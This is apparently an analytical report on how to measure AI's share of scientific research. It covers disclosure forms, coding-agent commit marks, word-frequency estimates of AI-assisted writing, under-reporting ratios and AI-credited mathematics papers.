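The categories measure AI's share of the work, although the organisers sometimes describe them as levels of autonomy. An AI system that writes all the code while a person dictates each function belongs in category D, and so does one that works alone overnight. The two cases would be far apart on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale.

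The bigger limitation is that people could not submit papers in which AI had played a small role, so the 56.7% figure does not represent science as a whole. AI and machine learning accounted for 64.3% of submissions, so many authors were studying their own field. Of the authors who gave an affiliation, 78.8% were in academia and 15.2% in industry, and 40.5% of the human co-authors were from the United States. Some had built AI research systems and wanted to test them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), for example, describes submitting a paper to get feedback from the AI reviewers. Such authors have a reason to automate as much as possible, whether or not it is the best way to do the research.

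The submissions also varied in quality, and an automated check flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in more than half of them. A count of papers in category D would give each flagged paper the same weight as a sound result.

The comparison between stages is more useful than the totals, because the figures for all four stages come from the same papers. The exercise also shows that authors will fill in such a form when a conference requires it. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar form. They have published the submissions, reviews and checklists, so others can compare the authors' answers with the papers.

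### The same paper on three forms

To show how these records differ, the table applies CRediT, AID and the Agents4Science checklist to the arithmetic paper, ignoring the conference's rule that AI must be the first author.

| Stage | CRediT | AID | Agents4Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | Conceptualization: the researcher | No entry | A |
| Designing the experiment | Methodology: the researcher | No entry | B or C, in a single answer for design, code and running |
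| Writing the code | Software: the researcher | Data collection method: AI wrote most of the code | Same answer as for design |
| Running the experiment | Investigation: the researcher | No entry | Same answer as for design |
| Analysing the results | Formal analysis, validation and visualization: the researcher | Data analysis: AI drafted part of it. Visualization: AI drew the charts | B or C |
| Writing up | Both writing roles: the researcher | Review and editing: AI drafted and edited text | B or C |

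The CRediT column would be identical if the researcher had never used an AI system, so even a million such records would show how people divide up work but nothing about automation.

The measurer would learn from AID which tool the researcher used and that it helped with code, analysis, charts and text. Only the word "most" indicates how much of the code AI wrote, and this researcher just happened to include it. A GAIDeT declaration would list much the same tasks and include the assurance of full human supervision.

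The Agents4Science checklist records how much AI contributed to each stage, but the amount depends on what the researcher counts. Design and coding would have taken four weeks without AI and took one and a half with it, so AI replaced more than half of the labour, which suggests C. A researcher who counts decisions might choose B, since people made every design decision. In analysis and writing, AI replaced exactly half of the labour, so the answer could be B or C. The checklist also combines design with coding, although people did all of the design and AI did most of the coding.

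None of the three records the afternoon when the researcher noticed test problems in the training data. CRediT's validation role comes closest, but someone who only reran the script would get the same credit. They also wouldn't show that the project took 6.5 weeks instead of 10.

### Marks that coding agents leave

Authors have to fill in all of these forms themselves, but in code the AI system can record its own part. Most programmers store their work with Git, which keeps a project's history as a series of commits. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author's name, a date and a short message. When a coding agent makes a commit, it can add a line to the message that begins "Co-authored-by" and gives the agent's name. Some agents instead commit under their own account. Both methods link the agent to particular changes in particular files, which is much more detailed than a statement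 about a whole paper.

The mark is easy to lose. If a programmer reviews an agent's changes and then commits them personally, only the programmer's name appears. Code that someone copies from a chatbot has no mark. Teams often squash several commits into one before adding it to the main version of a project, and whoever rewrites the commit message can drop the mark. Users can also turn the mark off in some tools' settings or tell the agent to leave it out.

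Marked commits can also overstate an agent's contribution. If a person rewrites most of what an agent produced but keeps the line crediting the agent, every change in the commit looks like the agent's work. The number of marked commits is therefore a rough minimum for how many commits involved an agent, but not for how many lines the agent wrote.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Like the disclosure rate, this is a yes-or-no measure, so a project where an agent fixed one typo counts as much as one that an agent wrote from scratch. To the extent that the count depends on marks, it could also rise because more tools add them by default.

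Commit marks also don't show which decisions an AI made, only that it took part. Anthropic's study examined about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

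This split resembles the pattern at Agents4Science, where people were more involved in the earlier stages. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the samples are so different. But the sessions include all kinds of work, not just research, and the study leaves out non-interactive use, which is a substantial part of the total and where planning by AI would be most likely to show up.

### An AI role in CRediT or a separate declaration

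NISO could add AI to CRediT in two ways. It could create a fifteenth role, such as "AI assistance", for the person who used the system. Forecasters would gain little from this, because it would only add another yes-or-no record of AI use. Or NISO could let authors assign the existing roles to an AI system, so that a paper might list both the researcher and Claude under software. Forecasters could then track the share of papers that credit AI in each role, and see whether it was spreading from software into methodology and conceptualization.

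The best argument for recording AI's part in a project as structured data is that the infrastructure exists. Publishers already tag contributor roles, Crossref now accepts them and OpenAlex makes them searchable. *AICID* (2026) similarly argues for putting AI contributors into publication data, so that people could find them by searching a database instead of reading the papers. It proposes a permanent identifier for each AI system that acts as an author, linked to the ORCID (a researcher's personal identifier) of the person who operates it. If a paper contained fabricated data, the link would identify the person responsible.

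Opponents worry that listing software alongside people as contributors would blur who is accountable for the work. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) rejects even the word "scientist" for these agents, and argues that the people who use them must oversee them and disclose what the agents contributed. But the accountability argument for keeping AI off author lists is less persuasive against a CRediT entry, because CRediT doesn't decide who is an author and NISO recommends recording roles for people named in the acknowledgements too.

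The practical objections are stronger. No revision of CRediT is under way, and only a minority of papers use it. OpenAlex's software would also need to change, because it skips printed statements that it can't match cleanly to the byline, and a statement crediting Claude with the code would probably not match. Even if these problems were fixed, CRediT would have no field for a model's version or how independently it worked, both of which matter more for AI than for people. "Software: Claude" could describe autocomplete in 2024 or an agent that worked unsupervised for a week in 2026.

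A separate declaration can have whatever fields its designers want, and they can change it without waiting for NISO. But separate declarations also fragment the records. AID and GAIDeT divide research into different tasks, so their counts can't simply be added together, and every new scheme makes this worse.

A declaration that borrows CRediT's vocabulary would avoid much of the problem. *Best practices in software citation* (2026) describes one, the Model Influence Statement, in which authors report a model's roles with reference to CRediT and can add free text and important prompts. They can answer "unknown" to any question, so they don't have to guess at facts such as what data a company trained its model on. The statement is voluntary, and it would need a field for autonomy before forecasters could use it to track more than tasks. But a separate declaration like this looks better for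 measurement. If it used CRediT's role identifiers, a database could list the AI system's roles in a paper alongside each person's, and NISO would not have to change any of the 14 roles.

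## How much AI use goes undisclosed

AI-use statements record only what authors choose to report, so measuring undisclosed use requires an independent estimate. Most such estimates are based on the wording of the papers, and they suggest that AI helped write more than half of recent papers in astronomy and biomedicine. In three large collections of published papers, fewer than 1% disclosed AI use. At two computer science conferences, however, 40% and 64% of papers included an AI-use statement, so the extent of under-reporting varies widely between groups of papers.

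### Estimating AI use from wording

Large language models favour certain words. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 candidate terms in MDPI journals. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of articles containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% to 22.8%, and the share containing "enhance" rose from 28% to 65%. People use these words too, so a single "underscores" doesn't show that a paper had AI help, but the size of the shift across thousands of papers indicates roughly how many did.

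There are two main ways to turn the shift into a percentage. The *mixture method* treats a collection of papers as a blend of human and AI text. If *a* is the AI share, then for every word:

observed frequency = (1 − *a*) × frequency in human text + *a* × frequency in AI text

Suppose a word appears in 2% of abstracts that people wrote alone, in 12% of abstracts that AI wrote or edited, and in 5% of this year's abstracts. If *a* is the share of this year's abstracts that AI wrote or edited, then 5 = 2(1 − *a*) + 12*a*, so *a* = 0.3, or 30%. In practice, researchers use many words at once and choose the value of *a* that best fits all of them.

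The human frequencies come from papers that predate ChatGPT. The AI frequencies are harder to obtain because researchers usually have a model write or rewrite some text and count the words, so the estimate depends on the model and the prompt. If the AI frequency in the example were 7% instead of 12%, the same data would give an estimate of 60% instead of 30%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, cite two teams that used this method on computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 18% and 35%.

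The *excess-word method* avoids the problem by comparing how often each marker word appears with what its trend from before ChatGPT would predict. Researchers attribute any excess to AI. In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. The 17-point gap means that AI contributed to at least 17% of the abstracts.

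The true figure must be higher, because the gap leaves out AI-assisted abstracts that don't contain "these" and those that would have contained it anyway. Correcting for the second group is simple. AI could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, and the 17-point gap is 25% of 67, so the minimum rises to 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues look for any of a large set of words, so that they also catch AI-assisted abstracts that lack a given marker word. Suppose AI helped with half of all papers, and one marker word appears in 20% of the unassisted papers and 60% of the assisted ones. The word then appears in 40% of all papers, which is 20 points above the unassisted rate. The correction raises the estimate from 20% to 20/80, or 25%, which is half the true share. Now suppose that 50% of the unassisted papers and 98% of the assisted ones contain at least one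 word from a large set. The observed frequency is 74%, and the corrected estimate is 24/50, or 48%, which is close to the true 50% because nearly every assisted paper contains a marker.

Older studies mostly reported the gap alone, which is why they put AI use in 2024 at only 12% to 16%. For the same year, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 31% for biomedical abstracts and 52% for full papers. Some recent studies still report only the gap. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025, and both figures are probably too low. A forecaster who plots estimates from different studies on one chart could therefore mistake the effect of a better method for a sharp rise in AI use.

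### How many papers show signs of AI

Holzwarth and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They estimate that AI helped write 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. For December 2025, their estimate is 89%.

These percentages count a paper if AI helped anywhere in it, and authors have more opportunities to use AI in longer sections. To compare sections fairly, the researchers also took a random 255-word passage from each. The table gives both sets of estimates for December 2025.

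| Part of the paper | Anywhere in it | In a random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper, without the abstract | 89% | 40% |

Authors evidently use AI most where they explain and argue, and least where they describe what they did. The bottom row is the most useful for estimating AI's share of the writing. Although 89% of papers show signs of AI somewhere, only 40% of random passages do. The 40% figure is probably a little low, since AI can edit a short passage without leaving a marker word in it, but the two figures are clearly far apart.

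In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) dispute the excess-word method's results for full papers. The method checks whether a word appears anywhere in a paper, and any word is more likely to appear in a longer one. The typical astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. When Saad and Ting applied the same calculation to neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which AI use should not make more common, it indicated AI use in 51% of papers when it should have indicated none.

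This is a serious objection to the 89% figure, although a test on astronomy papers can't show how large the error is in biomedicine. The estimates for short passages avoid this problem because the passages don't get longer over time. If 68% of passages from discussion sections showed signs of AI in December 2025, AI must have helped with at least about two-thirds of the papers. The true share for that month is probably between two-thirds and 89%.

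Saad and Ting's own method counts how often marker words occur in a given length of text. They applied it to 207,111 astronomy papers and estimated that AI helped write 54% of those from 2025 and 87% of those from the first half of 2026. The 2025 estimate ranges from 36% to about 80%, depending mainly on assumptions about how scientific English would have changed without AI.

Estimates like these will get harder to make because authors have learned to avoid well-known markers of AI use such as "delve", which peaked in 2024. According to Saad and Ting, marker words were 3.5 times as common in AI-assisted papers as in other papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as common by 2026. A method that ignored this change could show AI use falling while it was rising.

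Saad and Ting correct for this by measuring how AI-assisted papers now read in a sample of 392 whose authors disclosed AI use. The text-based estimate therefore depends partly on disclosure, which it is supposed to check. If authors who disclose AI use include twice as many marker words as authors who use AI without disclosing it, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 points. Nobody knows whether they do, because no one can identify the second group.

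### Testing the 40-to-1 ratio

The best-known figure for under-reporting comes from He and Bu, who collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 (about 70%) required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing, two allowed it without disclosure, and the rest had no policy on it. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

He and Bu then used the mixture method on the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. AI text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. This is weak evidence about whether authors obey the rules, because nearly all the journals that permit AI allow it for writing and editing, so their rules gave authors no reason to use it less. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so their comparison includes papers published before the policy existed.

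He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, or about 0.1%, that disclosed AI help with writing. At the start of 2023 the rate was only 0.01%, but by the first quarter of 2025 it had reached 0.43%. Their estimate of AI text for that quarter was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* reported that only one in 40 papers suspected of using AI discloses it. The ratio comes from dividing one overall percentage by another that measures something different, not from checking each suspected paper for a disclosure statement.

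The estimate of AI use seems to come from the abstracts in the main dataset, while the disclosures come from a much smaller sample of full papers. He and Bu also pool the words from many abstracts, so an abstract in which AI rewrote one sentence adds less to the estimate than one that AI wrote entirely. A disclosure counts as one paper in both cases. A ratio of 40 to 1 implies that the AI share was about 17%. Using Holzwarth and colleagues' 77% for full papers in 2025 instead would raise the ratio to about 180 to 1. The two studies cover different journals, so 180 isn't a better estimate, but the difference shows how much the ratio depends on the method.

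Some undisclosed AI use breaks no rule. Matsubara (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure when AI edits or revises a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling, and argues that the criteria are unclear. Word frequencies can't distinguish these uses, so the ratio measures how much AI use goes undisclosed but overstates how often authors violate a policy.

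He and Bu may also have missed statements that have their own section, because the 76 disclosures come from the methods and acknowledgements. The computer search included a pattern for headings that put "AI" first, such as "AI declaration", but that pattern wouldn't match a heading such as "Declaration of generative AI use".

The sample for the key quarter was small, too. Only 4,513 of the full papers were from 2025, so a rate of 0.43% represents at most about 19 disclosures, and chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 25 to 70. The data are also nearly two years old, and because papers take months to appear, many were written in 2024.

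Saad and Ting provide a cleaner comparison because they took both numbers from the same papers. In 2025, 0.81% of astronomy papers disclosed AI help with writing and an estimated 54% had such help, a ratio of about 66 to 1. They also checked 150 papers without a recorded disclosure and found no disclosures that their search had missed. They conclude that the search overlooks disclosures in fewer than 2% of papers, but 2% is more than twice the disclosure rate. If the search had missed that many, the true disclosure rate would be about 2.8% and the ratio about 19 to 1.

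In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran 7,251 articles from the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* through Originality.AI, a commercial detector that flags a text if more than 10% of it is probably AI-generated. The share of flagged articles rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. They checked the 195 flagged articles individually and found that six, about 3%, disclosed AI help with writing.

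The detector makes mistakes in both directions. Before AI chatbots became popular, it flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a month, and most of those were probably false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of articles, about 70 of the 195 flagged articles were false alarms. It flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed using AI. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to reach the threshold, or the detector may have failed to recognise it.

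None of these ratios is very reliable on its own, but three studies that used different methods and examined different papers all found that only a few per cent of authors who used AI for writing disclosed it. That finding is probably right for published papers up to 2025.

### Journals that ask every author

Searches of published papers can miss disclosure statements, but a journal that asks every author about AI use at submission has an answer for each manuscript. Two medical publishers have reported such answers.

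*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. The researchers later gave a rate of up to 6% in *Author AI Disclosure*, a reply to a reader's letter.

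The BMJ Group made disclosure of AI use mandatory in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts, and contrasted this with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers reported using AI. The higher survey figures cover any use of AI in research, so they aren't comparable with disclosures about a single manuscript.

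A fairer comparison is with a spring 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, which Holzwarth and colleagues include in a table of earlier work. In it, 28% said they had used AI to edit a paper, about five times the BMJ rate. Their own estimate for biomedical abstracts in 2024, 31%, gives almost the same ratio. The estimate for 2025 abstracts is about 13 times the JAMA journals' rate for May 2025.

Both comparisons are rough, since authors differ between medical journals, including in how much help they need with English. Still, 5 or 13 to 1 is much lower than 40 to 1. Asking every author seems to reveal many uses that the published paper would never have mentioned. Most authors who use AI for writing apparently still answer no, or believe that their use doesn't count.

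### Why computer science conferences report so much more

Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences and examined papers from two of the 35. An AI-use statement appeared in 12,577 of 19,525 submissions (64%) to ICLR 2026 and in 1,290 of 3,216 accepted papers (40%) at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. If every paper had involved AI use, there would have been 1.6 such papers for each one with a statement at ICLR and 2.5 at EMNLP, so the true ratios can be no higher.

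Nearly all the ICLR statements report some use, so denials of AI use can't explain the high rate. Part of the difference from He and Bu's 0.1% comes from the search method. Mohapatra and Pruthi had an AI model read each paper, and at EMNLP they also read the checklists that authors fill in. A keyword search of a few sections would probably have found fewer statements. In a check of 100 papers, the model and human readers agreed completely on which ones contained a statement.

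The papers are also more recent than most of those in the medical studies, but that can't be the main reason, because the rate at the JAMA journals had reached only about 6% when the researchers later replied.

The rules probably matter more. ICLR threatened to reject papers that broke its broad rule and encouraged authors to give the disclosure statement its own section, while EMNLP authors could answer on the checklist. But the BMJ Group's rule was also mandatory, so a requirement alone doesn't produce a high disclosure rate.

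The research field may also explain part of the difference in disclosure rates. Many authors at ICLR and EMNLP build or study language models, and they may be less ashamed of using one. Nobody has tested how much of the difference comes from the field and how much from the threat of rejection, because no study has applied the same rule in both computer science and medicine. Forecasters therefore can't apply one venue's disclosure rate to another, even after correcting for how many authors use AI.

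A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee informative statements, either. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that didn't share authors. In it, the authors report using an LLM to polish the text, but not for the ideas, research methods or experimental design. An AI-text detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. Many authors may have asked a chatbot to write their disclosure.

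This is a particular problem because statements about what AI did *not* do would be valuable to a forecaster, and about half of the ICLR statements include one. If authors copy the denial along with the rest of the text, a count of papers in which AI wasn't used in the research will include many whose authors never considered the question.

### What authors disclose

Most disclosure statements are about writing. The table shows what authors reported at the two conferences and the two medical publishers. The last column gives the share of all papers that report AI help with coding, which is the disclosure rate multiplied by the share of statements that mention code.

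| | Papers with a disclosure | Disclosures that mention editing or better writing | Disclosures that mention code | All papers that report AI help with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 submissions | 64% | 96.5% | 16.1% | 10% |
| EMNLP 2025 accepted papers | 40% | 81.4% | 23.3% | 9% |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% | 87% | 1% | 0.06% |
| JAMA Network submissions, 2023–2025 | 2.7% | 50% | Not reported | Not reported |

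*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, an earlier conference abstract, gives the BMJ Group's figures for individual tasks. Only 15 of the 25,114 manuscripts had a disclosure of AI use for writing code, and 44 had one for collecting or analysing data. At the JAMA journals, data analysis and statistics accounted for 11.8% of the reported reasons for using AI, but so few authors declared any use that this is only about 0.3% of manuscripts.

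The 10% figure for code at ICLR is the most relevant one here for AI R&D automation, because the papers are about machine learning and AI systems appeared to help most with coding in 2025. It almost certainly underestimates how many authors used AI for coding. A third of submissions had no disclosure statement, and an author who regards a coding assistant as an ordinary tool may mention only the help with wording.

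Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, found a similar emphasis on writing across many fields. The study drew on 21 million full-text articles and included a manual review that sorted 150 passages from AI-use statements into overlapping categories. Of these passages, 71% reported help preparing the manuscript, 21% reported other help, such as writing code or searching the literature, and 9% described AI as a scientific instrument or the thing under study. No AI use was reported in 11%, so a count of papers with an "AI disclosure" heading would record some non-users as users.

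Authors mostly disclose the uses of AI that other researchers think least need disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate 21 tasks from 1 (authors needn't disclose AI use) to 5 (they always should). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing new hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96, and editing a paper for readability below 2.5. Yet only 2.1% of ICLR disclosure statements mention synthetic data, while 96.5% mention editing.

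This mismatch may exist because authors polish text with AI far more often than they generate data with it, as Mohapatra and Pruthi acknowledge, rather than because they hide the more important uses. The statements can't show which explanation is right, and text-based estimates can't either, because synthetic data leaves no marker words in the paper.

Researchers in the same survey seem to agree with forecasters that how independently AI worked is worth knowing. Their ratings rose by about half a point when they imagined that AI had done most of a task with only loose supervision, and fell by slightly less than that with close supervision. About 62% also wanted disclosure statements to describe human oversight. The participants volunteered, so they may care about disclosure more than most of their colleagues do.

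### Help with writing and help with research

Text-based estimates are weighted even more towards writing than the statements are. Saad and Ting define their estimate as the share of papers whose prose shows traces of AI, and exclude help with code or ideas that leaves no such trace. In the arithmetic project, the AI system drafted some of the text, so the paper would probably count as AI-assisted whether or not AI had also written code. If the researcher had written every sentence alone but left the coding, experiments and analysis to an agent, a text-based estimate would count the paper as having no AI involvement.

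These figures would be a poor measure of research automation, as the differences between countries show. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI helped write 85% of papers from South Korea in 2025 and 28% of those from the United Kingdom. The figure was 37% in countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% elsewhere. The obvious explanation is that AI helps people write in a second language, so the gap doesn't mean that South Korean laboratories have automated three times as much of their research as British ones.

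Several studies of disclosure are biased toward AI use in writing, because their designers wanted to compare disclosures with AI-generated text. He and Bu noticed that papers since 2023 often described using AI in the research itself, and had an AI model filter those passages out. Saad and Ting's search requires a word related to writing or editing. Wolfrath and colleagues excluded acknowledgements that mention AI only for code or figures, so their own paper, which acknowledges GPT-4o's help in writing the analysis code, would count as not disclosing AI use.

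These choices suit a study of writing, but they mean that 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.81% don't estimate how often authors disclose AI's part in research. The ratios of 40 or 66 to 1 don't apply to research tasks either. Authors might report an AI-designed experiment more readily than an AI-polished paragraph, because it matters more to the result, or less readily, because it reflects worse on them.

Authors sometimes mention AI's part in the research when describing their methods instead of in an AI-use statement. Dunivin searched for papers that used a language model as an instrument or studied one, while excluding most passages that looked like AI-use statements, and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026. Many of them test or compare models, which doesn't necessarily mean that AI did any of the research. But about 40% used models from only one family, which Dunivin takes as a rough sign that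 the authors were applying a model to some other question, such as by using it to classify documents that a person would once have read. Counting those papers would come closer to measuring AI's role in research than counting statements about using AI for grammar, but it would still miss coding agents that authors mention only in an AI-use statement or not at all.

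## Mathematics papers, where AI's part in the research itself is reported

Authors who disclose AI use mostly report help with wording, but mathematicians now often report help with the research itself. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human intervention.

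AI's contributions are also unusually easy to report in mathematics. A paper consists largely of numbered theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones), so an author can write that a model proved Lemma 2.8, whereas the researcher in the arithmetic project could only write that AI helped with the code. A proof's validity also doesn't depend on who found it, and some authors check theirs by computer in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A lemma credited to a model is therefore likely to be a real part of the result.

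The same features make mathematics a poor guide to AI R&D automation. Because computers can check formal proofs without human help, AI companies can generate almost unlimited feedback for training their models. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles written by mathematicians and other scholars, gives this as the reason the companies find mathematics attractive. Mathematicians also rarely wait weeks for an experiment to finish. AI's share of the work is probably higher in mathematics than in fields that depend on long experiments, so forecasters shouldn't assume the same share in AI research.

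### An audit of 152 papers

De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, wanted to know how many colleagues already use AI for research and how they report it. The audit covered two arXiv categories close to De Bie's own work, classical analysis and representation theory. De Bie opened every new submission from 14 to 18 September 2026, including papers cross-listed from other categories, and recorded any AI-use statement. A keyword search would have missed statements under unusual headings. The full list of papers and statements is public, so others can check the classification.

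| What the authors report | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no statement) | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No use of AI | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| Use for language, typesetting or figures only | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| Use for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |
| Total | 76 | 76 | 152 | 100% |

Of the 67 papers with a statement, 79% report using AI for the mathematics. At ICLR, nearly all disclosures mentioned editing and far fewer mentioned code. De Bie's table doesn't show how many of the mathematics papers also used AI for wording, because a paper that reports both uses appears only in the mathematics row.

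De Bie then wrote individually to all the papers' authors, about 300 people, and asked them to disclose their AI use or state that they had used none. De Bie thanked those who already had a statement and sometimes suggested improvements to it. By the time De Bie published the results in October, 33 replies had arrived, a few of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their paper. Others refused to name the model they had used.

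The replies could have revealed what happened in the papers without a statement, but De Bie describes the replies and does not tally them. Because De Bie's emails asked for statements, a recount of the same 152 papers may now find more of them.

### How many of the papers used AI for the mathematics

The 85 papers without a statement leave a wide range for the true share. If none of them used AI for the mathematics, the share is 53 of 152, or 35%. This minimum assumes only that the statements of AI use in the 53 papers are correct.

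If all 85 did, the share is 138 of 152, or 91%. This maximum assumes that the authors' reports are accurate for the other 14 papers, six with no reported use and eight with only other uses reported.

A third calculation assumes that the papers without a statement resemble the rest, in which case 53 of every 67 papers, or 79%, used AI for the mathematics. This is the weakest assumption of the three, because authors choose whether to write a statement. Those who used no AI may think they have nothing to report, and De Bie found that they sometimes need some convincing to report this. That would make 79% too high. It would be too low if heavy users keep quiet for fear of being judged, a worry that *The Disclosure Tax* describes among mathematicians. De Bie's experience with non-users suggests that the true share is more likely to be below 79% than above it.

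However, if AI contributed to the mathematics in only 24 (28%) of the 85 papers without a statement, the total would be 77 of 152, a majority. AI therefore probably contributed to the mathematics in most of the 152 papers, although the audit doesn't prove it.

The missing statements create much more uncertainty than sampling error does. They leave a gap of 56 percentage points between the minimum and the maximum, while sampling error on the 35% is about eight points either way if that week was typical of the two categories. ArXiv has more than 30 mathematics categories, however, and the others may differ from these two.

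### How quickly disclosure has grown

Epoch AI tracked a larger set of papers and found that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution. De Bie's comparable figure for any reported use, a month later, was 40% (61 of 152 papers). By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

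Only the 4% and 25% figures come from the same series, so plotting them with the 40% and 50% figures as one curve would be misleading. De Bie's figure covers two categories in one week. "About half" could mean different things depending on which papers are in the total and whether help with wording counts as a contribution. The figures are consistent with a continuing rise, but how fast the share rose after August is uncertain.

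Abrishami's 6% and De Bie's 35% probably differ mostly because their definitions do. De Bie's mathematics row includes any mathematical use, while Abrishami's figure covers only substantial contributions. In August, about a quarter of the papers that acknowledged AI credited it with a substantial contribution. If the same proportion held among De Bie's 61 papers, that would be about 15 of the 152, or 10%. A forecaster who quotes 35% as the share of papers in which AI "did the mathematics" would be exaggerating.

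Better models probably explain part of the rise since April. *Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory* (2026) says that its authors made little use of AI because they had their core results before April, when they believe the tools first became able to prove substantial new theorems. But mathematicians may also have become more willing to report AI use. In June, the Leiden Declaration urged them to include a section on tools and computing resources in every paper. Either change would raise the disclosure rate, so the rate alone can't show how much each contributed.

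Papers also appear long after the work begins. The new ideas in *Chowla's non-vanishing conjecture over F_q(T)*, a paper from September 2026, date from June 2019 to April 2026. As projects that started with the newer models replace older ones like this, disclosure of AI use could keep rising for some time even if the models stopped improving.

AI can also change the number of papers. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. In *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Sloman (2026) reports that journal editors are also receiving more AI proofs than they can vet.

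Such an influx can move the disclosure rate in either direction. Suppose 20 of 100 papers disclose AI use, and people then use AI to produce 50 more. If all 50 disclose it, the rate rises from 20% to 47%, although work on the original 100 hasn't changed. If none of them do, it falls to 13%. SODA required disclosure, but Kretschmer considers its policy too vague to have worked. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few of those who complied gave enough detail to be useful.

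### What "use for the mathematics" can mean

De Bie advises authors to name the models they used and the sections, theorems or lemmas involved, and to say whether they used AI for exploration, proof or review. De Bie recommends *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026) as an example. Its conjecture is that two families of algebraic objects contain equally many members of each size.

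Enomoto's closing note credits each main contribution to the author or to a particular model. One entry begins "Fable 5 discovered the equidistribution conjecture", and others list which cases each model proved. Enomoto chose the research directions and brought in a theory that became crucial to several proofs. The note also records that Fable 5's first conjecture was false and that GPT-5.5 quickly found a counterexample. Later, while translating the paper into Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol exposed gaps in two arguments that several AI reviews had missed, and then repaired them.

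*The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) describes its use of AI much more vaguely. Its authors name six models and list uses from literature search to outlining proofs. They say the models helped develop the proofs, "in some cases proposing key arguments", but don't link any argument to a theorem or lemma, so a reader can't tell how much of the paper depends on AI. In De Bie's table, this paper and Enomoto's would each count as one paper that used AI for the mathematics.

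Papers with very different amounts of AI involvement would too. The Chowla paper credits its authors with all the new ideas and with carrying them out, apart from three exceptions that it calls minor technical points. In *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), the sole author attributes the main ideas and the core proof to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a precise list of the lemmas AI helped with may not show how much a paper needed AI or people. *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width* (2026) presents a main result that its authors first proved without AI. They then asked three models for alternative proofs of two important lemmas and adapted the suggestions for the published version. Someone counting the lemmas with AI-suggested proofs would wrongly conclude that AI was essential to the result.

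In *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra supplied the whole proof of a central proposition, including a lemma that it stated itself. But working out what the new theorem should say depended on a lower bound that the author had found earlier without AI. When the author asked GPT-6 Astra for bounds of this kind, it didn't find this one, though it could prove the bound once it had the statement.

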